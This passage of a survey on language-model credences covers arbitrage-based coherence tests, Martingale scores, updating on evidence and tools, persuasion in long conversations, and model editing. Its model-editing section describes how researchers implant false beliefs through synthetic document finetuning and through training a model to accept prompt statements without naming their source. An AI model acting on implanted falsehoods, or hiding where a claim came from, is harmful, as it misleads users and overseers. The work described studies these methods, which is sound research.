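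If both do, then over a long enough series of patients they agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds in all but a fraction δ of cases. This matches Aaronson's bound, and the reason is similar. Suppose that after the doctor says 0.3, the model replies 0.1 for half of the patients and 0.5 for the other half. If the replies are calibrated, the average squared error falls from 0.21 to 0.17. This drop of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 gap between the doctor's prediction and the model's. Each further round of substantial disagreement lowers the error again, and because the error can't fall below zero, the number of such rounds is limited. So the more rounds they take to agree, the more accurate the result is compared with where they started.

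For predictions about d quantities at once, the bound rises to d/(ε²δ). If the doctor only needs to choose a treatment, the two can instead tell each other which one they would recommend, stopping when each thinks the other's choice is within ε of the best. This takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds, regardless of d, because the condition now has to hold only for each pair of recommendations. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 100 quantities, exchanging predictions could take 200,000 rounds, while exchanging recommendations would take at most 200.

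The two parties don't need a common prior here because both can correct their predictions against the outcomes. For a question that arises only once, such as whether a new technology will cause a disaster, they have no record of past outcomes to use. Collina and colleagues also give a guarantee for single conversations, but it requires both parties to be Bayesians with a shared and correct prior.

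Agreement alone is poor evidence of accuracy. Aaronson notes that two agents who ignore all their evidence and both say 1/2 agree before exchanging any messages. Calibrated and perfectly rational people can also agree before they have shared what they know. Suppose two fair coins are flipped, Ana sees one and Ben sees the other, and the question is whether the coins match. Both say 1/2, and telling each other their credences will never change them, although Ben would know the answer if Ana told him what her coin showed.

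## Experiments on whether language models' credences fit together

The theorems describe reasoners that follow some rule. Nobody designs a language model to follow de Finetti's rule, so the only way to find out whether its credences fit together is to ask it questions.

Researchers mainly get credences from a model in three ways. They ask it to write down a probability, read off the probability it gives to "yes" as the next word, or ask it for a plain yes or no many times and take the share of yeses. These methods can give different results. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared the first and third methods on 100 real events. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.165 with written probabilities and 0.239 with the share of yeses in ten tries, which is barely better than always saying 0.5. A model that would write 0.7 may answer yes all ten times, which counts as a probability of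 1. Reading off next-word probabilities can also go wrong without anyone noticing. In Dragonevskiy's first run, one answer option was a Cyrillic letter that clashed with the start of the Russian word for "true", which inverted the answers.

These experiments therefore test a model's answers, which, as Andrews and Sarkar point out, may not correspond to anything it believes. A model with a coherent internal estimate might report it badly and give incoherent answers, while another might give coherent answers only because it has learned to make its numbers add up. Users still have reason to care about the answers, because they act on them.

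### Early tests

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used a test from psychology. They gave four models 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, and asked separately for the probability of each event and of combinations of the two. They then added and subtracted the answers in ways that should give zero, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). As with people, the error depended on how many terms were added and how many subtracted. Sums with equal numbers of each stayed closest to zero, and sums with more added terms came out too high.

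We'd expect this if something pulls every answer towards 0.5. Suppose a model's answer is (10θ + 1)/12, where θ is a coherent underlying credence. If A has credence 0.3, "B but not A" has 0.2 and "A or B" has 0.5, the model answers 0.33, 0.25 and 0.50. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.08 too high. The pulls cancel when a sum has equal numbers of plus and minus terms. Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation of this kind, in which the model mixes its estimate with a prior, although a simpler account based on random noise fits their data about as well. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

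Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten such checks to forecasting questions. They counted a failure when the answers were at least as inconsistent as giving a claim a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. On questions from forecasting platforms, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the checks on negation, 56% of those on two wordings of the same question, and 27% of those in which one event implied another.

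### Searching for the best guaranteed bet

A list of checks can miss violations that involve several answers at once. Andrews and Sarkar instead calculated the arbitrage profit, which covers every way a set of answers can be incoherent. They used 100 stock-days, each a stock paired with a date between August and December 2025. They gave the model the stock's last 60 daily returns but not its name. The next day's return, measured in standard deviations, could fall in one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or above 1. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and the model gave a probability for each in a separate session. They then used a linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to find the best set of bets against the answers.

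In one case, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they come to only 0.7833. With a total stake of 1 euro, the bettor buys a third of a ticket on each of the two narrow ranges, for 26.1 cents in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 27.2 cents. The payouts on the tickets bought and sold cancel, so the bettor keeps 1.1 cents whatever the return is.

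The 15 models' average arbitrage profits ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A forecaster that answered 0.5 to all 14 questions would have a profit of 0.25, because its credences in the four ranges would add up to 2. Even GPT-OSS-120B had a profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, and rounding could account for only 0.00005.

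Brier scores covered a much narrower band, from 0.197 to 0.216, partly because daily stock returns are hard to predict. If 12% of returns fall in each outer range and 38% in each inner one, a forecaster who always states these frequencies scores about 0.195, and even a skilled forecaster could do little better. The two rankings were still similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some models' training data may have included the period's stock prices, which could have affected their accuracy scores, but GPT-OSS-120B came out before the period began.

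Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions. Of their 365,100 queries, 345,500 went to GPT-OSS-120B, so these results concern the most coherent of the 15 models. Adding questions that linked two stocks, such as whether both would fall sharply, raised the average profit by 0.0024, and adding questions that linked several days also raised it. Extra questions can never lower the profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared question sets of equal size. Sets with tighter logical links still had higher profits, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

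Irrelevant remarks raised the profit more, in some cases tenfold. The worst were a note that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" and one expressing optimism about the stock. Even a mention of having had coffee that morning made a difference. A stray number could have this effect by pulling every answer towards it, since the same note accompanied every question. Suppose the model would have given 0.40 to an event and 0.60 to its complement, and the note moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 0.70. The answers become 0.43 and 0.61, and a bettor can earn 0.02 from the pair.

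Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made it more coherent, but instructing it to start from those frequencies made it less coherent, and so did showing it a news headline about the company. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions.

### One question at a time

Yang and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion with Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on live prediction markets. They tested two relations. If exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their probabilities should add up to 1, and all 21 models and variants met this condition more than 99% of the time. If one outcome implies another, the first should not be more likely than the second. For example, bitcoin can't be more likely to end 2026 above $220,000 than above $200,000. Scores on this second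 test ranged from 90% to nearly 100%.

The design explains much of the difference. Prophet Arena's prompt asked for the probabilities of all of an event's outcomes at once, so a model could make them fit together as it wrote. The prompt also included the latest market prices, and a model that stayed close to them would usually have been coherent without any reasoning. The implication test was also lenient, since it checked only which probability was higher, so a model that gave both bitcoin prices a probability of 0.40 would pass.

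When Andrews and Sarkar changed only the format, putting all 14 questions in one query, GPT-OSS-120B's arbitrage profit fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same effect when they tested three models on three basic rules of probability, using questions about politics, technology and other news. When the questions came in separate chats, the models broke most of the rules in more than half of the scenarios. When all the questions came in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one out of 30. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation that keeps their answers consistent across separate chats.

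Coherence within a single chat is easier to achieve and less informative. A model that has just written 0.40 for an event can subtract that from 1 when asked about the complement, and the two answers will then fit together however bad the first one was.

Newer models can do well even in separate sessions. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven on the law of total probability. For example, a model might give a news source a 0.7 chance of being careful. It might give the source's claim a 0.9 chance of being true if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. Its overall credence in the claim should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from such sums by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. All seven came close on synthetic problems that stated every probability and so needed only arithmetic. Gaps tended to be larger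 when prompts used words like "usually" or when a claim had several parts. DeepSeek V4-Pro contradicted itself on some problems even when the prompt gave every number.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate unstable answers from lasting contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equal average gaps. But GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging over several wordings should remove much of its incoherence. Gemini's gaps tended to persist in every wording, and averaging would not remove the persistent ones.

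### Training models to be coherent

If models can be coherent when they see related questions together, training might make them coherent when they don't. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes that a developer make up events with known logical relations, such as "rain in Boston" and "rain in Boston but not in New York", and ask the model about each separately. The model would then be penalised by the arbitrage profit, which is the amount a bettor could guarantee by betting against its answers. This requires neither human ratings nor waiting for outcomes. By de Finetti's theorem, if the profit is zero, that set of answers is coherent.

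Andrews reports no training experiments and stresses that the penalty can't replace other training signals, because a perfectly coherent model may have terrible beliefs. He cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found that it also became more consistent on Paleka and colleagues' checks.

Dragonevskiy argues that predicting text can itself make a model incoherent. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who asserts a claim, and half from one who denies it. The first writes formally 80% of the time, and the second writes informally 80% of the time. Since style is evidence about who is writing, the best predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.8 when the question is formal and 0.2 when it is informal. A bettor can ask informally and buy a ticket from the model for 20 cents that pays $1 if the claim is true, then ask formally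 and sell it back for 80 cents, making 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data or a bigger model wouldn't help, because 0.8 and 0.2 are the correct probabilities that the text will assert the claim.

One could object that responding to evidence about the author is rational. Dragonevskiy replies that a user's choice of wording is not evidence of whether the claim is true, and that training on text alone never teaches the model this. The theorem covers only pure text prediction, so it doesn't show whether the further training companies do before release corrects this problem.

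Dragonevskiy looked for such gaps in four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and decided beforehand to drop the project if the median arbitrage profit was below 0.05 for all of them. The median was 0.024 or less for every model. Dragonevskiy then examined the data more closely and found that bets across two question formats, one in Russian and one in English, earned an average of 0.15 against the smallest model and 0.06 against the largest. This fits the theorem, but Dragonevskiy acknowledges that it doesn't test the theorem, because the pattern was found afterwards.

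The low medians were also less reassuring than they looked, because extreme confidence can hide incoherence. A model that is certain of every claim passes any check on paraphrases or conjunctions, though it fails on negations. In the largest model, an off-the-shelf version of Qwen2.5, at least 90% of the credences on each type of question were above about 0.95 or below about 0.05, even though some questions were about invented objects, where 0.5 would have been the reasonable credence. This model did have trouble with negations and with staying consistent across formats, mainly on facts it didn't know well, such as which of two mountains is higher.

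The training experiments penalised the smallest model for wrong answers about facts and for whatever a bettor could earn from its answers to a claim and its negation, or to two wordings of one claim. The profit on negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the four runs, the model became coherent by giving answers that no longer depended on the truth, and its accuracy on simple chains of reasoning fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found two forms of this collapse, one in which the model answered 0.5 to everything and another in which it gave extreme answers that were consistent with each other but unrelated to the facts.

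Answering 0.5 to everything is a perfect solution if the bettor can use only these pairs. Andrews and Sarkar's 14 questions would reveal that those answers are inconsistent, but adding questions can't force a model to be informative. A model that gave each of the four ranges a probability of 0.25 every day would pass that test too.

Dragonevskiy therefore added a calibration term, a Brier penalty on claims whose truth is known. The table shows the average guaranteed profits after training.

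| | Original model | Facts only | Facts and calibration term | Facts, calibration term and bettor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Two wordings of one claim | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

Eight of the ten runs with all three parts met the stability standard. The calibration term accounts for some of the gain on negations, because it scores both a claim and its negation against the truth. Only the bettor made the model more consistent across wordings. Accuracy on new facts was 0.85, about the same as the 0.83 from training on facts alone.

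The method also worked on a second small model, Phi-3.5. One of four runs on a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed, although a few later runs with adjusted settings did not. A single author ran these experiments, using questions built from templates and models far smaller than the leading ones. They show that training against a bettor can work, but not that it would work for a large model answering ordinary questions.

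Dragonevskiy also tried a method that needs less compute, which leaves the model unchanged and moves its answers to the nearest coherent ones. This raised the share of correct answers on negation pairs from 53% to 61%, but lowered it on pairs of wordings from 50% to 47%. The drop is consistent with the theorem that such a move improves the Brier score in every world, because the Brier score can improve while fewer answers are correct. Suppose a true claim gets 0.55 in one wording and 0.05 in the other. Moving both to 0.30 improves the average Brier score from 0.55 to 0.49, but puts both answers on the wrong side of 0.5, where only one was before.

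### What the tests can show before the outcomes are known

The arbitrage profit is a lower bound on a model's largest error, because it equals the distance from the model's credences to the nearest coherent ones, and the true probabilities are coherent. If the profit is 0.20, at least one answer is 20 or more percentage points away from the true probability. A profit of zero doesn't show that the answers are accurate, since coherent credences can still be wrong.

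Incoherence can also signal errors larger than this minimum, as the rank correlation of 0.91 suggests, but stronger models may simply be better at both coherence and forecasting. The correlation also depends on which rule is checked. On market questions, Paleka and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between a model's Brier score and its violations of the rule for conditional probabilities. On questions drawn from the news, violations of the negation rule had a correlation of −0.36 with the Brier score, so models that broke that rule more tended to forecast slightly better.

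Comparing answers from the same model controls for general ability. In all seven of Potash's models, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Answers with large gaps were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as answers with small ones. Part of this follows from arithmetic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The gaps could still help someone decide which answers to check by hand.

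Checking consistency is most valuable for questions that nobody can score yet. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about single-day stock returns two, five and ten years ahead. Its average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the figure for next-day returns.

Incoherence may become less useful as a warning sign once developers train models to remove it. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy some of their checks, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate or do better on the other checks. Dragonevskiy's collapsed runs scored well on coherence, and only questions with known answers revealed that they had failed.

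## Experiments on how language models revise their beliefs

Coherence is a property of credences held at one time. To study revision, researchers measure how a model's answers change after letting it think for longer, giving it new evidence, altering one premise, filling its context with text, or editing its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training.

### Thinking for longer

A model that reasons before answering often changes its view along the way. Under the martingale property, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the change from the view it started with. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested this with a regression:

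change in belief = M × initial belief + constant + error.

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero. If M is 0.10 and beliefs that start at 0.5 don't move on average, then beliefs that start at 0.8 rise by 0.03 on average, and beliefs that start at 0.2 fall by 0.03. He et al. call this pattern entrenchment.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a machine learning conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, type of question and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. These figures are per reasoning step, so the effect can build up. Telling the models to think critically barely helped. But when two copies of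 a model debated a forecast, the score was negative in 12 of 18 combinations, though none of the 18 differed significantly from zero.

A positive Martingale Score can mean that the model ends up too confident or that it started out too cautious. If 80% of the claims that a model first puts at 0.6 are true, reasoning that moves it to 0.8 produces a positive score and better forecasts. On forecasting questions, however, higher scores were associated with lower accuracy, which suggests that initial caution was not the main cause. A Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than the 0.25 that a model gets by always answering 0.5, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one slightly worse. This is a correlation across set-ups, and He and colleagues did not establish it for the paper decisions.

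The study's main weakness is that it relied on another model, GPT-4o, to judge how strongly the reasoning expressed a belief. GPT-4o's judgments correlated with those of other models at 0.75 to 0.78, and with those of two people at 0.88 and 0.72, on 20 problems or fewer. This agreement wouldn't reveal a bias that all the judges share. If they all rate longer arguments for the same conclusion as expressing firmer belief, they will find entrenchment in a model whose credence hasn't changed.

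In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had small models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with all their previous answers in view. They read the probability of each option directly from the model, so they needed no judge. A model's own answers contain no new information about the question, so the average probability of each option should stay the same. With Llama 3.1 8B, these averages drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

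The models did not settle on better beliefs. On a set of commonsense questions, the model's settled view was right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when it answered once in the usual way. Putting five independently drawn answers in the prompt beforehand removed most of the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%. Kim and colleagues also trained the models to make their early predictions match their later ones, which reduced the drift further but had mixed effects on calibration. On science questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.125 for ordinary single answers. After the training, it was 0.194 with one earlier answer in the prompt and 0.085 with five.

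### Evidence in the prompt

A language model's own probabilities imply how much a piece of evidence should change its beliefs. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a speaker's favourite author is either Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the speaker's remark that they prefer "social observers". The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to this remark if the speaker admired Shakespeare, and if the speaker admired Austen. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio of the two probabilities is the factor by which the remark should change the model's odds between the authors. The researchers then put the remark first and measured how much those odds actually changed.

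They did this for models from five families with up to about 15 billion parameters. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 in the models they tabulated and was generally higher in larger models. But the changes were too small in every model. The slope of actual on predicted changes, which should be 1, was between 0.30 and 0.48. Llama 3.1 8B had a slope of 0.46, which means that evidence that should multiply the odds by 8 multiplies them by only about 2.6.

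Some of this shortfall may come from the measurement. The probability of one exact sentence is a noisy measure of how strong the evidence is, and noise in the predicted changes pulls the slope towards zero. The models were also trained only to predict text, so they differ from the assistants people use.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found the opposite error in five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models searched for the best combination of components, such as the catalyst ligand, solvent and temperature for a chemical reaction. They chose experiments in ten rounds, seeing each round's results before the next. After every round, another model read their reasoning and estimated the models' credence that each component belonged to the best combination. Akke and colleagues also inferred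 beliefs from the experiments the models chose, and the two measures correlated at 0.76.

Here the Martingale Score was negative, so high credences tended to fall and low ones tended to rise as data came in. A second test also suggested overreaction. It relies on the fact that a Bayesian's squared changes in credence add up, on average, to the reduction in its uncertainty. A credence that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and back to 0.5 has moved a long way without reducing uncertainty. Any reasoner may do this occasionally, but one that does it regularly is overreacting. All five models' credences moved too much on every dataset where the researchers measured beliefs, even when the prompt replaced the chemistry with unrelated labels. They moved about three times as far after the first results as after later ones.

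Noise in the measurements can produce a negative score by itself. If a judge reads a steady belief of 0.5 as 0.6 in one round and as 0.5 in the next, a high belief appears to have fallen. Akke and colleagues simulated a perfect Bayesian with a realistic amount of noise, and its score was −0.035. Their correction raised this to 0.002, but the language models still overreacted. The same kind of noise would have lowered scores in the study by He and colleagues, so it can't explain the positive scores they found. However, the correction assumes that errors in different rounds are independent, so it doesn't remove a judge's lasting biases.

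The findings of entrenchment and overreaction are compatible because the two experiments give the model different text. In the work by He and colleagues, the model receives no new facts while it reasons, so only its own argument builds up in its context, whereas the biochemical study gives it new results every round. A model that gives too much weight to whatever is in its context would become entrenched in the first experiment and overreact in the second.

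Akke and colleagues found other signs of this. The reasoning models wrote about exploring in 92% of their reasoning, but kept choosing experiments close to those already listed in the prompt. The models explored more when the researchers removed the list and left them with a statistical tool trained on the same results. Neither study tested its models with the other's design, and the models come from different generations, so the evidence for a single cause is indirect.

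Whether a reasoner updates too much or too little may also depend on the strength of the evidence. Akke and colleagues cite experiments in which people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. A reasoner that always doubles its odds, whatever the evidence, would show this pattern. It would overreact to evidence that should multiply the odds by 1.2 and underreact to evidence that should multiply them by 10. This pattern could help explain why Imran and colleagues found updates that were too small.

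### How far to trust a tool

Models can also get evidence from tools, for example by running a program or searching Wikipedia. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, derive a rule for how far this should move a prior belief. Let P be the model's credences in the possible answers before using the tool, Q the credences that the tool's output supports, and λ the weight on the tool, from 0 to 1. The revised credences R should stay close to both, so they minimise

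(1 − λ) × D(R, P) + λ × D(R, Q),

where D(R, P) is the expected extra logarithmic penalty for forecasting with P if R is correct. The solution is the logarithmic pool of P and Q, with weights 1 − λ and λ. With two possible answers, this moves the model's log-odds a fraction λ of the way towards the tool's. If the model gives the correct answer 0.95, the tool supports it at 0.70 and λ is one half, the revised credence is 0.87.

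Zhao and colleagues prove that the best weight is zero whenever the model's log-odds for the correct answer are at least as high as the average log-odds that the tool would give it. The expected logarithmic penalty is a convex function of λ, and its slope at λ = 0 is

(1 − p) × (the model's log-odds − the tool's average log-odds),

where p is the model's credence in the correct answer. If the slope starts at zero or above, convexity keeps it there, so more weight on the tool never helps. If it starts below zero, a small weight does help.

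This result depends on the pooling rule, which doesn't account for independent evidence. If the tool's evidence were independent of the model's, support of 0.70 for the correct answer should raise the credence from 0.95 to 0.98. The model also can't apply the threshold directly, because that requires knowing which answer is correct. In practice, Zhao and colleagues instead compare how concentrated the final credences are with and without the tool.

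The threshold helped predict where tools caused harm. In tests of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, tools turned a right answer into a wrong one in 15.2% of cases where the model's initial belief in the right answer was stronger than the estimated support from the tool, compared with 0.5% of other cases. Some of this difference arises because strong beliefs in the right answer have more room to fall. When the researchers randomly reassigned the changes in log-odds among questions, 6.1% of these strong beliefs fell from above 0.5 to below it, compared with 15.3% in the real data. Reassigning the changes only among questions of similar difficulty from the same dataset gave 10.2%.

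Using a tool can make a model's answer worse even when the tool works perfectly. In one question, the model had to find the number of ways to choose 82 things from 85. It first gave credence 0.99 to the correct option, which accepted both 98,770 and the number of ways to choose 3 things from 85. The Python output showed that all three were equal. The model then switched to an option that listed only 98,770, again with credence 0.99.

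The way a clue is presented also affects how often it misleads a model. Zhao and colleagues took misleading clues from cases where tools had done harm and presented them to three models in different ways. On average, the clues overturned 49.8% of right answers when presented as a tool's result, 44.1% when presented as background context, and 69.2% in a prompt framed as reflection. The rate was only 19.1% when the prompt presented the clue as a tool's result but limited its authority. A Bayesian could reasonably trust a tool more than a stray remark, but that wouldn't explain why the reflection frame overturned the most answers. These rates are much higher than ordinary use would produce because the researchers selected cases where harm had already occurred.

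### One changed premise

In a logic puzzle, the premises determine which answers should change. In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) asked small models whether a claim was true, false or uncertain, then changed one premise and asked again. The test separates three failures: inertia (keeping an answer that is now wrong), over-flipping (changing an answer after an irrelevant edit) and abstention (falling back on "uncertain").

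| Model | Puzzles | Right before the edit | Right after | Inertia | Over-flipping | "Uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30 | 30% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30 | 67% | 47% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 65% | 45% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 20 | 95% | 85% | 20% | 10% | 35% |

Qwen3-1.7B was right every time an edit added support for the claim, and wrong every time an edit removed the support or added a fact that defeated the claim. It failed to give up beliefs, which is the part of revision that AGM was designed to handle. Qwen3-0.6B never over-flipped, but only because it answered "uncertain" to everything after the edit.

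With 20 puzzles, one answer changes accuracy by five percentage points, and all four models are very small by current standards. The results show that these failures occur and that a model can reason well from fixed premises without revising its beliefs well. They don't measure how common the failures are in leading models.

### Long conversations

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions, had them debate the topic with another model for ten rounds, and then asked again. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers, compared with the 50% expected if the second answers were chosen at random. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9%. When the other model used a specific persuasion technique, GPT-5 changed up to 72.7% of its answers.

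These questions have no agreed answers, and a reasoner should respond to good arguments, so changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. But a reasoner who knows that someone is trying to change its mind should expect persuasive arguments whether or not they are right. It should condition on a persuader having chosen them, which would weaken their effect.

Reading had smaller effects. After reading long texts by political and historical figures, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions, the most of any model. When models looked up material on the same topics themselves, they changed between 1.7% and 10.8% of their answers. Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied taking a side. GPT-5 changed 40.6% of these choices after a debate. Under persuasion, stated opinions changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as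 the conversation went on. A brief check of a model's opinions could therefore miss later changes in what it does.

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) chose propositions that it would clearly be a mistake to stop believing, such as that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. They challenged these beliefs without offering evidence against them, for instance by telling a model that friends should trust each other or that it couldn't verify its sources. Across the 16 models they tested, they found conversations in which models abandoned such beliefs, either accepting the false claim or suspending judgment. Some newer models held out for longer. Because the researchers varied their approach until something worked, the study shows that models can abandon these beliefs but not how often they would.

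### Editing stored facts

Developers sometimes need to change a fact stored in a model's weights. The usual methods adjust the weights until the model completes a sentence differently, such as ending "The Space Needle is in" with "London". Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that model editing is belief revision and has the same unsolved problems. AGM requires the revised beliefs to include the new one and be consistent, but which other beliefs must change depends on a plausibility ordering, which an edit doesn't supply.

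If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both Canadian, or both something else. A person would use the claim's source and supporting evidence to decide between these possibilities, but an edit comes with neither. Even with a source, the right conclusion depends on the model's background beliefs, which tests of editing rarely examine. Hase and colleagues also question whether a model has a single set of beliefs to edit, since it can imitate many people.

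Researchers built a test of editing language models' beliefs in which the right answers are known. They generated noisy sentences from a database of facts, trained a language model on them from scratch, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. The Bayesian model gives the exact posterior probability of every related claim after an edit. The edited language models' probabilities consistently differed from these posteriors because the edits carried over poorly to related facts.

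Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, got much better results by describing the whole revised world. To implant the false belief that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they wrote a detailed account of a world where this is true, including background and likely consequences. Another model turned the account into 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents, and the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on these along with ordinary web pages. In this method, called synthetic document finetuning, the developers answer the AGM question themselves by deciding what else changes.

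They then tested whether 24 false beliefs like this one affected reasoning that didn't mention them. For the cake belief, they asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on the documents usually applied the false belief, as did models given a persuasive description of it in the prompt. Models with weights edited directly using AlphaEdit, a leading method, mostly did not. The documents state some consequences, so a model may remember part of what it seems to infer, but the budget estimate is several steps removed.

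When challenged, models often abandoned beliefs from the prompt. They kept most of the beliefs from the documents, even after a warning that they had learned something false and a four-turn debate with a model arguing against those beliefs. In a separate test on a Qwen model, extra reasoning also made little difference. However, beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were still inconsistent. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

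Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements in a smaller model. The probes could detect most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones, which were about events after the model's training data ended and some recent events before then. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods, since the probes may pick up on the style of the synthetic documents.

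The method needs a new training run for every fact. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) instead trained one 8-billion-parameter model to believe whatever statement appears in a marked part of its prompt. They measured how often it acted on a new false statement without mentioning where the statement came from. On simple questions, this rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

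On questions about causes and rough estimates, the model applied most kinds of false statement nearly as often as models trained on that one statement, but it abandoned them more easily when users challenged it. Despite its low starting figure, the original model often reasoned from the statements too, but it said that they came from the prompt, which is a sensible way to treat an unverified claim. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not naming the source. This raised the rate on some tests, but they warn that it also makes the measure harder to trust, since a model can learn to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the statement more deeply.

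A revision should also leave unrelated beliefs alone. Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, taught seven models to label even numbers and multiples of 5 "positive" and multiples of 3 "negative", excluding numbers that fit more than one rule. They left multiples of 4 out of this training, and the models mostly labelled them "positive" like other even numbers. They then taught the models that multiples of 4 are "negative", while repeating examples of the original rules.

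Most models learned the exception but also began to mislabel other even numbers. This happened less with multiples of 5, so the models hadn't simply become more inclined to answer "negative". The same pattern appeared whether the researchers retrained all the weights, trained a small add-on or just put examples in the prompt. Park and Choi suggest that a model uses the same internal mechanisms for cases it has treated alike. This would explain both why it can apply a rule to numbers it has never seen and why it struggles to revise the rule for only some numbers.

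## What forecasting systems and prediction markets show in use

Prediction markets and forecasting systems give probabilities for events before the outcomes are known, so we can later check the probabilities against what happened. In a prediction market, people trade tickets that pay €1 if an event occurs, and a ticket's price serves as the market's probability for that event. In 2010 Yahoo ran a play-money market that let people bet on thousands of combinations of results in the American college basketball tournament. To be coherent, the prices of all those tickets had to come from one probability distribution over 2^63 possible outcomes.

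### A price for every bet

A market that only matches buyers with sellers works badly with thousands of different tickets, because many bets find nobody to take the other side. The economist Robin Hanson's solution is an automated market maker, a program that is always willing to trade. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, describe how his logarithmic market scoring rule sets prices. The program counts the tickets qₛ it has sold on each world s and calculates

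C(q) = b × ln Σ e^(qₛ/b).

A trader who changes the counts from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The current price of world s is e^(qₛ/b) divided by the sum of these terms over all worlds, so the prices of the worlds always add up to 1. An event's price is the sum of its worlds' prices. The larger b is, the more money it takes to move a price.

Suppose the prices of the eight worlds in the ferry table equal the credences before the harbour's call, and b is €100. A dock worker buys 152 tickets on "the ferry will be late" for about €83, which raises the ticket's price from 0.36 to 0.72. The purchase multiplies the weight of every late-ferry world by the same factor, so the price of rain also rises, from 0.40 to 0.55, although nobody has bet on the weather. If the dock worker had pushed the price of a late ferry almost to 1, the price of rain would have risen to about 0.67, the credence the islander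 reached by conditioning on the news.

If the ferry is late, the dock worker gains €69, which is 100 × ln(0.72/0.36). If it is on time, the worker loses €83, which is 100 × ln(0.64/0.28). Traders therefore earn money under this rule by improving the logarithmic score of the market's forecast. A trader who wants the highest expected profit from a single trade, and can afford it, will move the price to their own credence.

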